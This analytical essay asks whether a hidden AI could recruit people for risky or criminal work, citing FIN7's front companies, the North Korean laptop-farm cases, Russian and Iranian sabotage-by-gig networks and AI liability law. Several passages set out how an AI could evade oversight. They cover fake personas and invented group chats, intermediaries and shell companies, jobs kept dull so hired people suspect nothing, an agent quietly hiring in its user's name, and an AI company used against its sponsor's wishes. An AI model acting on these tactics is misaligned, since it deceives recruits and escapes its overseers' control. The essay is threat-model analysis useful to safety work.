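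The agent could invent several people who agreed with each other, but none of them had done any work for the project. That may not be why the maintainer refused, since he or she could have read the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

A persona can also outlast the agent that created it. In one exercise, an agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and reused them. Although a recruit might doubt an AI's promises because it could soon be switched off, a persona passed between agents could keep building a reputation. The recruit still couldn't tell whether the new agent would honour the old promises.

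AI can also easily fake a group of people. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real group discussions from ones written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both now old models. Longer discussions weren't significantly easier to judge, and accuracy was close to chance once they reached 16 posts. A recruiter could therefore show a doubtful recruit a long, invented discussion among satisfied former recruits.

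### How cheap fakes lower trust in everyone

Fraud by friendly phone call used to be expensive on a large scale, because a person had to make every call. If software can make the calls for almost nothing, impostors will call as readily as honest people, and a friendly call will no longer help the listener tell them apart.

Lavan and colleagues found, while looking for something else, that better fake voices made listeners more likely to doubt real ones. They played the same 40 recordings of real people, mixed with fakes, to different groups of listeners. Listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the fakes were easy to spot, 62% when the fakes were good clones, and 72% when both kinds of fake were in the mix.

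An honest anonymous recruiter has to pay more because others cheat, and better fakes raise the price further. Suppose a job takes $1,500 worth of a recruit's time, honest recruiters always pay, impostors never do, and the recruit deals only with recruiters who will speak to him on the phone.

| Impostors per 100 honest recruiters | Impostors who can fake the call | Chance that a caller is honest | Pay needed to tempt the recruit |
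|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 99% | just over $1,515 |
| 10 | 10 | 91% | just over $1,650 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | just over $3,000 |
| 400 | 400 | 20% | just over $7,500 |

The fakes get better between the first and second rows. Between the second and third, there are also more of them, because cheaper fraud attracts more fraudsters. The honest recruiter behaves the same way in every row, yet in the last row he has to offer about five times as much as in the first.

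An AI that pretends to be human counts as honest in this example if it pays its recruits. It would therefore face the same rising price as a human stranger. The disguise is most useful while fakes are rare, and it becomes less useful each time one is exposed.

People seem to be adjusting slowly. When Lavan's listeners had to tell voice clones from real voices, they leaned towards answering "human". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is a person. If they take his advice, they will also be less trusting of honest strangers and of companies that hire online. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* describes how Andrew Losowsky advertised an engineering job and received more than 400 applications in 12 hours, many with signs that the applicant was invented. Fraudsters also copied his organisation's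 logo, sent job seekers fake tests and a contract signed in the chief executive's name, and asked for their financial details. Afterwards, employers had reason to trust applications less, and job seekers had reason to trust offers less.

### Checks a recruit could demand

A recruit can respond by checking more, but checks take time and may annoy a genuine recruiter or expose the recruit himself. Let s be the chance that the stranger is a fake in some way that matters, L the recruit's loss if so, e the share of fakes that a check would catch, and k the cost of checking. The check is worth making when

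esL > k

If s is 0.2 and a check catches half of all fakes, the check is worth a tenth of what the recruit could lose. For an errand that takes $10 worth of time, that is $1, so he will only glance at the profile. For the $1,500 job it is $150, which justifies a video call and a search for the company. For a theft that could cost him $2 million it is $200,000, which easily justifies traveling to a meeting if that would settle whether the recruiter is fake.

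Meeting in person is the check that an AI is least able to pass alone. A lawful local employer can easily meet an applicant, so refusing would be odd. A criminal has a good reason to refuse, because the recruit might bring the police. An AI offering criminal work can therefore refuse to meet without raising as much suspicion. Suppose a recruit initially thinks there is a 10% chance that he is writing to an AI, and that an AI would always refuse to meet. If only 5% of human employers would refuse, a refusal raises his estimate to 69%. If 60% of human criminals would refuse, it raises his estimate to only about 16%.

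Meeting a recruiter in person also does little to rule out a police sting, because an undercover officer will turn up and have a plausible name. A recruit who is more afraid of prison than of dealing with an AI learns more from someone he already knows who can tell him how the recruiter has treated other people.

Vouching works only if the person vouching has the right individual in mind. Losowsky knew someone at a company on one applicant's CV, and this contact confirmed the man's employment and recommended him highly. In the video interview, the applicant said it felt freezing in his North Carolina town, where it was 82°F (28°C) that day. Losowsky then showed his contact a screenshot, and the contact said the applicant was not the man they had recommended.

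Software could in principle copy the face of someone the recruit knows, so the recruit's safest course is to contact that person through a number or address they already have. Even a good imitation of the person's writing might then fail, because the real person would deny having sent the messages.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested how well an AI could imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of the researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds they chose between the AI and a friend imitating the researcher, and picked the AI in seven. Given the small numbers, neither result differs reliably from chance. The game steered players away from questions such as what one of them gave the other for a birthday, which a suspicious recruit could ask. The paper cites earlier work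 in which imitations failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The best judges are therefore people who know the supposed recruiter, provided the recruit can reach them.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to replace such acquaintances with a credential. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans a person's iris and issues a digital ID that its holder can use to show he is a unique human being without giving his name. This could make mass fakery much more expensive, because one operator couldn't create a thousand IDs alone. But an ID shows only that a person obtained it, not who is typing or whether he is honest or works for the police.

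If people can sell or rent their IDs, the protection an ID check offers depends on the price of an ID. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operations often set up social media and dating profiles with IDs that cost $70 to $100. Iris-based IDs might cost more because the scan requires a live person, though that person could still hand over the account afterwards. At $100 each, a thousand IDs would cost $100,000, which would discourage someone sending bulk offers of errands. The price of a single ID would hardly deter a recruiter with $500,000 to spend on one theft.

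The following table is a judgment from these costs and cases, since nobody has tested recruits at every level of risk:

| What the recruit thinks he could lose | Check he would probably want | Could an AI pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| An hour ($10) | A plausible profile and a normal chat | Yes |
| A week's work ($1,500) | A company that exists, perhaps a video call | Probably by text, less surely on video |
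| A job or career | Confirmation through a known number or a shared acquaintance | Rarely |
| His freedom ($2 million) | Someone he already trusts to vouch for the recruiter, perhaps a meeting | No |

People often demand much less proof than the table suggests. Romance-baiting victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone they have never met, sometimes after only a short video call with a faked face. The fraudsters first let them withdraw small profits, so by the time the sums are large, the victims think they have already checked that the scheme is genuine. An AI that raised the stakes this gradually might never face the strict checks in the lower half of the table, because a recruit who feels safe sees no reason to ask for them.

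## People and companies that lend a face, a name and a legal identity

An AI that can't attend a meeting or pass a strict identity check can pay an intermediary, a person or company that lends a recruiter its own face, name or legal standing. Criminal groups and governments have relied on intermediaries for years. Records from several court cases show how many companies were fooled, what the intermediaries earned and how long their prison sentences were.

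### What an AI cannot do in law

Only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can own property, make a contract or answer a lawsuit. AI systems are not legal persons, at least under US law, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* An agent may control a cryptocurrency account, but it can't own the money in it, and nobody can sue the agent if a payment goes wrong. Courts have to attribute the agent's actions to some person or company, even actions that neither the user nor the developer expected. At least four US states also explicitly forbid AI personhood, as Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note in *The Rights Monster*.

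An intermediary can sign a lease, open a bank account, register as an employer and appear in court. For example, when the company Andon Labs let an AI agent hire staff, Andon Labs was their formal employer.

Legal standing matters most to a recruit who thinks the job is lawful. The man in the earlier example values a week of his time at $1,500 and is offered $2,000, so he needs to be 75% sure of being paid. At 60%, he refuses. If a registered employer signs the contract, and he thinks a wage claim would succeed half the time, his chance of getting the money rises to 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) and he accepts. The signature doesn't help a man hired to commit a theft, because he can't take his claim to court. An intermediary can still reassure him by meeting him in person and by risking its own reputation and freedom.

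Human intermediaries differ mainly in how much they know. A knowing agent understands the scheme and works for a share of the proceeds. A paid helper provides one service for a fee and avoids learning what it is for. A deceived employee thinks the job is lawful. A shell company has a registered name and perhaps a bank account, but no staff or business.

| Intermediary | What it lends | What the recruiter pays | How it tends to fail |
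|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing agent | Contacts, judgment and a face | A share of the proceeds | He sells the secret or takes over |
| Helper who asks no questions | A name, an address, a bank account | A fee | Police trace the name or address |
| Deceived employee | Skill and a clear conscience | An ordinary salary | He works out what he is doing |
| Shell company | A name for contracts and accounts | Registration costs and a person to sign | Somebody looks for its staff |

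### FIN7's security companies

FIN7 was a hacking group of more than 70 people that stole over 20 million payment card records from American restaurants, casinos and hotels. It recruited some of its hackers through Combi Security, a supposed cybersecurity company with headquarters in Russia and Israel. According to the Justice Department's *Three Members of Notorious International Cybercrime Group “Fin7” in Custody*, Combi claimed to offer penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's computers with permission to find weaknesses. Its website listed several of the group's victims as clients. The indictment, which SC Magazine quotes, accuses the group of falsely telling recruits that they would do legitimate tests. The disguise suited the work well because the same acts are legal when the client has agreed to them.

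After US prosecutors exposed Combi in 2018, FIN7 set up another company, Bastion Secure. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* reports findings by Gemini Advisory, a fraud-research firm. Bastion advertised on Russian and Ukrainian job sites for programmers and system administrators at $800 to $1,200 a month, a plausible starting salary in the region. It copied most of its website from a real company. An applicant interviewed by text message, completed some test assignments and had to sign a contract and a non-disclosure agreement. An AI could have done all of the recruiter's work. It would have needed a person or company mainly to pay the salaries through a bank, and it could have avoided that need by paying in cryptocurrency.

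Gemini's analysts think FIN7 deceived its staff to save money. An employee paid $1,200 a month earns $14,400 a year, while an accomplice given 5% of a $2 million ransom would get $100,000, about seven years' salary. A deceived employee doesn't ask for extra pay for a danger he doesn't know about, and if the company pays monthly, he risks at most a month of unpaid work.

The deception became harder to keep up once real work began. One applicant was a source for Gemini. His first real assignment gave him access to a "client's" network with no legal paperwork, and his supervisors were interested only in its files and backups. They threatened a heavy fine if he installed antivirus software. He became suspicious, and Gemini's analysts found that the programs he had received were disguised versions of FIN7's hacking tools. He was probably more alert than most applicants because he was in touch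 with fraud researchers, so the case doesn't show how quickly an ordinary employee would have noticed.

According to the Justice Department's *High-Level Organizer of Notorious Hacking Group Sentenced to Prison*, Fedir Hladyr joined FIN7 through Combi and admitted in his plea agreement that he soon realised it was a criminal enterprise. He stayed, and went on to run FIN7's servers and supervise its hackers. German police arrested him in 2018, and a US judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

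The Tesla employee learned what the job was before he had any tie to the man offering it, and he reported the offer. Hladyr presumably had colleagues, a salary and some work he could already be blamed for when he found out. This difference matters for an AI recruiter because a front company can turn an unwitting recruit into a witting one without a risky first approach. How often that works is unknown, because people who quietly resigned from Combi don't appear in the court records. Deceiving recruits is common, though. TechTarget quotes the security company FireEye on criminals who advertise work-from-home jobs to find people who will unknowingly forward goods for them.

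### The woman who hosted the laptops

North Korea has thousands of IT workers who use false, stolen or borrowed identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies. They have the skills to do the work, but an American employer usually sends a laptop to an American address and pays into an American bank account. An AI that could do remote work would have much the same difficulty, because it would need somebody to receive the laptop.

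TechSpot's *How North Korea infiltrated remote US jobs through a TikTok user* reports that Christina Chapman's involvement began with a LinkedIn message in early 2020, which asked her to "be the US face" of a company that placed overseas IT workers. Court documents suggest that she did not know everything about the people she was working for, but the work itself was harder to mistake for a normal business. She forged payroll cheques in the names of people whose identities had been stolen, and sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

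The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme defrauded 309 American companies and two foreign ones, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and that July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

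He also ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help, according to Fortune (2025). That is about 1% of the $17 million. If she started soon after the message, she earned about $50,000 a year. Someone who valued the loss of freedom and career at $2 million, as in the earlier examples, should have accepted that total only if the chance of being caught was below about 9%. But the risk grew with each laptop, so she may never have compared the total fee with the total risk.

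The North Koreans had to trust Chapman too, because employers paid the workers' wages into her accounts. The judge ordered her to forfeit another $284,556 that was due to them. This was about 1.6 times what she had charged in three years of hosting, so if she held it all at once, she could have made more by disappearing with it. Sceptics say an AI's front man could rob it, and this case shows how large the temptation can be, although Chapman had regularly sent money on.

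According to Fortune, North Korean workers sometimes buy identities from Americans and sometimes steal them. A seller provides only a name and perhaps some documents, and may never learn how they are used.

Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two US nationals in New Jersey, were knowing agents who also created shell companies, such as Hopana Tech LLC, to make remote IT workers appear to belong to real American businesses. The companies had no employees, but their accounts received millions of dollars. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced prison terms of 108 and 92 months. The scheme placed workers in more than 100 companies under at least 80 stolen identities and earned over $5 million for North Korea. The Wangs and four other American helpers received nearly $700,000, or about 14%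 of the revenue, compared with Chapman's 1%. The two investigations may have counted revenue differently, but people who knowingly take part and manage others would probably charge more.

### Who recruits the first intermediary?

The regress objection is that if an AI needs an intermediary because people don't trust it, it is hard to see why the intermediary would trust it. The AI can't solve this by using a second intermediary to recruit the first, because it would then have to recruit the second. An intermediary reduces the number of people who must trust the AI from a whole workforce to one, but that person still has to trust it.

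Kejia Wang's history supports the objection. In 2023 he travelled to China twice to meet people behind the scheme, including a former classmate who he knew was from North Korea. He then became the scheme's American manager and supervised at least five other helpers. The American helpers could meet their manager, who relied partly on someone he had known at school. Leukfeldt and colleagues found the same reliance on existing social ties in most of the cybercrime networks they studied, and an AI has no ties from school to draw on.

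Chapman's history supports the argument that a recruiter needs only one person among very many to accept. Her involvement began with a message from a stranger. If one person in 1,000 would accept an offer like hers, a recruiter who wrote to 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The people who declined would have little to report, because representing a foreign company is ordinary. Nobody has published how many such messages the North Koreans sent, so the one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration.

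The first intermediary may not have to do much. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), by Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, describes an invented scenario in which an AI agent hires people on the freelance site Fiverr, and they set up a company for it. But registering a company is routine paid work, and a person who does it for a fee only needs to trust that the customer will pay. The trust problem would return later, when the bank or a tax office asks the person named on the documents about the business.

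That person is also the scheme's weakest point. Each laptop in Chapman's house had a note with the employer and stolen identity it was used for, so a single search gave investigators most of what they needed. An FBI official said after her sentencing that even North Korea can't succeed without willing Americans like her. He had reason to stress her importance because he was announcing a success, but the scheme did depend on American addresses.

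A recruiter can protect itself by using several intermediaries who don't know each other, but this also gives the police more people to catch. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being caught in a year, independently of the others:

| Intermediaries | At least one still free after a year | None caught after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 34% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17% |

North Korea can tolerate what the right-hand column describes, because most of its workers are abroad and an arrest in Arizona doesn't reach them. The Wangs' scheme ran for a year after the search of Chapman's home, and Fortune cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which such intrusions rose 220% in twelve months. The same outcomes would matter much more to an AI that its developer could trace and shut down. The AI would have some protection if the intermediary thought his employer was a person,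 because the police might then spend months looking for somebody who doesn't exist.

The regress objection also assumes that the AI starts as a stranger to everyone. But an agent's user already trusts it and may have given it his card details and his login to a hiring site. The agent can then hire people in his name without persuading him of anything. He might not know he was an intermediary until he checked his account.

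### Who is guilty when the hired person doesn't know

Krook asks who would be criminally liable, mostly under English law, if an AI agent organised a crime through "taskers", people hired online for single jobs. He considers three main scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, such as making money, and the agent commits a crime to reach it. In the second, nobody can identify the user or find out what they asked for. In the third, a user starts a team of agents that hire taskers and pass instructions to each other, like a gang with several layers of management.

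| Scenario | User | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful goal | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on what he knew |
| User unknown | Nobody to prosecute | Unlikely | Depends on what he knew |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on what he knew |

The agent itself is never liable, because the law doesn't treat it as a person with a guilty mind.

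A tasker who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else is what lawyers call an innocent agent. Krook's example is an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing about the poison, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, not his wife, of murder. Guilt normally falls on whoever gave the instructions, but if that was an AI, there may be nobody to convict.

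English courts require an accomplice to know at least the essential facts of the crime. Krook adds that a tasker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may still be guilty, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. The law therefore gives more protection to someone who delivers a parcel without thinking about it than to someone who guesses what is in it and chooses not to check. An AI that wants cheap labour has a reason to make its jobs look as dull as possible, because a tasker who suspects nothing is calmer and legally safer.

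A tasker may be less safe legally than the doctrine suggests when the user is unknown. Krook points out that the tasker would be the only person the police could identify, and that they would have a strong incentive to find a way to hold him responsible. A recruit who understood this would put q, his chance of disaster, above zero even for a job that seemed innocent.

Krook also considers a user who deliberately orders a crime and a group of users acting together, which makes five scenarios with four parties in each. Of these 20 combinations, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are the AI agent, which can't be guilty in any scenario, and some of the developer's entries are marked "unlikely" rather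 than "no". The combinations are also not equally common. Most people who misuse an agent today probably intend to, and the law already covers them.

He proposes making users and taskers strictly liable (without proof of intent) for risks that have become common knowledge. This would make recruitment more expensive. A person should accept the $25 errand, which takes $10 worth of his time, if he is at least 40% sure of being paid. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a $5,000 fine because the job turns out to be part of a crime, he needs to be at least 60% sure. Honest customers would face the same increase, and the rule wouldn't deter taskers who hadn't heard of it.

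### Hiring by a party that no law recognises

In July 2026 an Iranian lawyer examined the same gap as a question of contract law in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. He had signed up with RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for errands, which claimed more than 776,000 registered workers. When an agent posts a job there and a person accepts, someone with legal standing has to be the other party to the contract. That could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. He found no settled answer, so a worker who isn't paid may not know whom to sue.

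It is also unsettled whether the worker is an employee. Courts in several countries have disagreed for a decade about drivers who work through apps. The more exactly a customer specifies the work, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee, and software can specify work very exactly.

The lawyer gives the example of a criminal who wants to know where somebody lives, works and sleeps. An agent could ask several strangers for one harmless-looking observation each, and only the agent and its user would see the combined result. The example is hypothetical, though states already hire strangers for small tasks under false pretences.

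He also found that the site settled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, not the stablecoins described in earlier reports. Card holders have normally shown their identity to a bank, so if the site accepts only cards, an agent on it already acts through a person or company that investigators can find. The payment methods also excluded the lawyer himself, since paid jobs weren't available in Iran, according to the site.

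Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, may give AI-run businesses a legal identity. In July 2026 its Secretary of State and the head of Norm AI, a legal software company, proposed an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), an AI agent would run the company's daily affairs, and the company could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. It would still need one member, either a human or another company. WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* reports that the agent would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would have to give the company enough capital, but would not otherwise be liable for its debts unless the member used it for crime or fraud. The draft covers a 30-month trial under a state regulator, and lawmakers expected to consider it in January 2027. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*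 (Quinn, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 19 November.

A person hired by an AIC would know whom to sue but might not collect much. Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, argues in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split their business among many entities with very little money in each. If an AIC with $1,000 in the bank owed ten workers $2,000 each, the workers would recover 5% of what they were owed. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October that the state's plan for AICs could shield powerful AI companies and their investors. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) also quotes a state representative, Frank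 Burns, who thinks protecting owners would encourage the use of riskier models.

A hidden AI would still need a first intermediary to set up an AIC, because somebody has to apply, put in the money and satisfy the regulator. An AIC would help an AI that already had such a sponsor and later began to act against the sponsor's wishes. That AI could hire people under a registered name, and they would have no reason to ask who was behind it. Somebody reading the log might discover what the AI was doing, provided it had recorded its activities truthfully.

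US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the bill could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. The bill had not become law by November, and the law firm describes it as a response to hacking, not hiring. One large AI provider's commercial terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A worker cheated by an agent might therefore have to pursue a small firm that never knew its software had hired him.

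## Small paid tasks from handlers nobody meets

Since about 2022, Russian and Iranian intelligence officers and European gangs have hired strangers through messaging apps to photograph buildings, paint slogans, start fires and sometimes kill people. These recruits run serious risks for an employer they have never met and often can't name, so their cases are the most direct test of premise 2, that people give risky help only to those they trust.

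European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. KCSI's *A New Era of Russian Sabotage* argues that the expulsions, together with better messaging technology, pushed the Kremlin towards a "gig economy" model, in which it pays people by the job. In an assessment quoted by RFE/RL, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, calls Russia's online recruitment of foreigners since the invasion "highly effective".

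### How many attacks, and how many arrests

AP's *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* describes a database of incidents that Western officials had linked to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus. A Kremlin spokesman denied to the agency that Russia had any connection with them. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) gives the count of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch research foundation. Bryjka, Dyner and Kozioł (2026), in *White Paper on Russian Acts of Sabotage and Subversion*, compare it with several others:

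| Who counted | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, an American think tank | January 2022 to March 2025 | 52 |
| Leiden University | 2022 to 2024 | 63 |
| AP | 2022 to late 2025 | 145 |
| ICCT | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 |

The totals differ mainly because the researchers set different standards. CSIS required at least three credible sources for each attack, while AP also included vandalism and cyberattacks. All four totals probably miss many incidents. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, according to ICCT, which attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Police rarely identify the people responsible, which makes it hard to show who gave the orders.

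The newest figures come from a November 2026 IISS study. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that arson attacks rose from seven in one twelve-month period to 14 in the next, which ended in September 2026, and incidents with explosive devices rose from four to 11. Arson's share of all recorded incidents rose from 7% to 16%, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 88. Russia apparently did less reconnaissance and intimidation but more physical damage.

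AP counted 26 arson and explosives plots in 2024 and only six in 2025 by the time of its report. Officials told the agency that Moscow had eased off in late 2024 and early 2025 to please the new Trump administration. But the IISS recorded a wave of 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025. Both accounts could be right, since the IISS also counts milder activity, but the disagreement is a reason not to draw much from any single year's count.

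Hvylya's *110 Sabotage Acts in Three Years* reports that ICCT's first count, made with the think tank GLOBSEC, found 110 operations, of which 89 (81%) took place and security services foiled 21. The true share carried out must be lower, because the count misses recruits who take an advance and do nothing. Arrests are also common. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026) reports that 16 of the 29 incidents the IISS recorded in Poland in the latest year ended in arrests.

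It is harder to say how many recruits the handlers found online. The IISS describes the largest group as unskilled people, often criminals or vulnerable individuals, whom Russia recruits online in large numbers. ICDS (2025), an Estonian think tank, says the messaging app Telegram accounts for the vast majority of online recruitment. Neither gives the share of all recruits who were found online, and ICCT also found many who came through friends, prison contacts or people they had known before the war.

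### Who takes the work

ICCT has gathered details of 172 people involved in these attacks. About 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. The groups in this table overlap:

| Characteristic | People | Share of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | 44 | 26% |
| Clear pro-Kremlin views | 26 | 15% |
| Aged 18 to 21 | 14 | 8% |
| Member of a hooligan group | 12 | 7% |
| Under 18 | 11 | 6% |
| Links to far-right extremism | 10 | 6% |

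The youngest were 16, but the largest group was people from former Soviet states living elsewhere in Europe, mostly in their thirties to fifties and often unemployed or in debt. Around half of the 172 people lived outside the country they attacked and left straight after the attack.

Nearly all the recruits wanted money, including most of those who sympathised with Russia. A paper by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that pay ranged from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes, according to the Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2026). Most of the travellers in ICCT's data got only a few hundred euros. Handlers often began with small payments for simple tasks, and over time offered more money for harder ones.

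These sums are tiny compared with the penalties. In January 2025 a Moldovan man set fire to a supermarket in Estonia as a test and then, with his cousin, to a Ukrainian restaurant in Tallinn. Police caught the two men in Italy. According to Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?*, an Estonian court sentenced the organiser to six and a half years in prison. His cousin, who hadn't known of the link to Russian intelligence, got two and a half years, of which he had to serve six months.

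Suppose a man values his freedom at only €10,000 a year, so that six and a half years in prison would be a €65,000 loss to him. Under the acceptance model, he should take a guaranteed €500 only if he thinks his chance of that sentence is below 0.8%. Arrests followed more than half of the Polish incidents. Even allowing for shorter sentences and for accomplices who got away, the expected loss was far greater than the payment.

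Trust in the handler can't have made up for the risk, because the job wouldn't have been worthwhile even if the recruits had been certain of getting paid. More likely, they thought they wouldn't be caught or were too desperate to weigh the risk. Premise 2 depends on people noticing when help is risky, and someone who doesn't notice will see only an unusually well-paid errand.

Trust still mattered between recruits. Roughly 90% of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, and friends were crucial in recruiting the young ones. The cousin in Tallinn was helping a relative, so he didn't have to trust a Russian officer. As with an intermediary, a distant handler may need to win over only one person in each group, because friendship or family ties can bring in the others.

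### What a state has besides money

A Russian handler may be as anonymous as an AI, but he works for a government that can cancel convictions and offer recruits a country to run to, which an AI in hiding could not do. ICCT describes people wanted or convicted in Russia whose names suddenly disappeared from wanted lists before they turned up in Europe as saboteurs. Three men who blew up a railway track in eastern Poland in November 2025 went back to Belarus immediately afterwards.

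Russia also recruits through existing relationships. Recruits among Ukrainian refugees from occupied regions were often approached by someone they had known before the war who now worked for the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Dieter S., who planned attacks on military bases and railways in Germany, had fought in a pro-Russian militia a decade earlier and stayed in touch with his former commander. These people also worked remotely, but with someone they had good reason to recognise.

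Of the 172, 26 believed in the Russian cause, and all but one of them knew who they were working for. They carried out some of the more sophisticated attacks and typically earned several thousand euros. An AI would have to find people who believed in it in the same way, or pretend to represent a cause that already had followers.

### A warehouse in east London

The best-documented British case involves both kinds of recruit. Dylan Earl, a drug dealer from Leicestershire who was about 20, was a believer in ICCT's terms and approached the Russians himself. He exchanged messages with a Telegram account that British police linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that the United Kingdom had banned as a terrorist organisation. Earl agreed to arrange an arson attack on a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that stored equipment bound for Ukraine.

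Earl didn't start the fire himself. He worked with Jake Reeves, whom he also knew through Telegram, and Reeves brought in a man who found others. Prosecutors said these men did it for money. One of them filmed the fire, which caused about £1 million of damage on the night of 20 March 2024.

According to press reports of the trial, the handler then complained that Earl had acted without approval and said this made it impossible to pay for the job. Earl had no contract, no escrow and no way to find the person behind the account. He kept working for the same account anyway, on a plan to burn a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian critic of the Kremlin. Police arrested him within weeks of the fire.

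AP reports that a trainee detective flagged the arson after realising that Ukrainians owned the business and that the building held communications devices used by the military. Otherwise it might have looked like an ordinary commercial fire. Earl and Reeves both pleaded guilty, and Earl became the first person convicted under the National Security Act 2023, a British law against hostile activity by foreign states. In July 2025 a jury convicted three other men of aggravated arson and cleared the driver, who denied knowing about the plan. That October the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison, Reeves to 12 and the three arsonists to between seven and nine.

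Earl's case is evidence against the idea that a handler who cheats a recruit quickly loses him. An unpaid contractor would normally stop work, but Earl seems to have cared about more than the money, and the handler had encouraged him to think he would become important. The men who started the fire needed neither that belief nor the handler, because one of them knew the person they were working for.

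### False flags

In a false-flag recruitment, the recruiter misleads the recruit about whom the work is for. Intelligence services used the method long before the internet. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that one of his agents posed as a Danish journalist and won the love of a woman who worked at NATO's military headquarters. She wouldn't have spied for the communists, but she was willing to help Denmark, a small ally. She was a devout Catholic and wanted to confess, so Wolf's service had a man pose as a Danish priest.

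The woman trusted a man and a country, and the service deceived her into placing that trust in the wrong party. It also needed people who could meet her to keep the story going. An AI might manage the journalist's letters, but it would have had to hire someone to meet her as the priest.

The FBI has used the same method. In 2009 an undercover agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer approached Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had worked on secret government programmes, and Nozette agreed to sell secrets. A judge later sentenced him to 13 years in prison. The case shows that a false flag can recruit a highly placed person, though Nozette met the agent face to face. It also gives anyone who receives an offer from a foreign service another reason to suspect that it comes from the police.

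Russian handlers use cruder versions. After one arson attempt failed, they offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. ICCT also describes a network of Russian-backed channels that posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. The recruit in such a case believes he is serving his own side. In the acceptance model, this belief lowers c, the cost of taking part, as a grudge does.

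Many recruits never ask for an explanation, so their handlers don't need to invent one. Some of those in the IISS study may not even have known what was in the packages they carried. Bryjka and colleagues report that several people detained by NATO countries said they hadn't known they were working for Russia. Detainees have a reason to say this, since a court may punish them more severely for knowingly working for a foreign service. The Estonian judgment is better evidence, because the investigation established that the cousin hadn't known.

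### Israelis working for Iran, and teenagers hired for violence

Israel is a hard test of the method because its people have strong reasons to refuse. Since 2024, Israeli police and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, have announced dozens of arrests of citizens who allegedly worked for Iranian handlers they had met online. The tasks began with graffiti or photographs and in some cases escalated to murder plots.

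Some recruits set their own limits. Elimelech Stern, a young man from Beit Shemesh, agreed to several jobs for a Telegram contact but, according to the Shin Bet, refused to kill anybody. Moti Maman, a businessman in his seventies whom Iranian agents smuggled into Iran to discuss assassinating Israeli leaders, asked for $1 million in advance. They gave him €5,000, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Maman behaved much as the acceptance model predicts. Once the job became serious, he wanted payment in advance instead of a promise, and the Iranians wouldn't risk $1 million on him.

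In a more worrying case, the authorities announced in October 2024 that they had arrested seven Israelis from the north of the country who had allegedly carried out about 600 tasks over two years, including photographing military bases, for hundreds of thousands of dollars. They worked as a group, like most of the people in ICCT's data, and operated for much longer than a disposable agent is supposed to.

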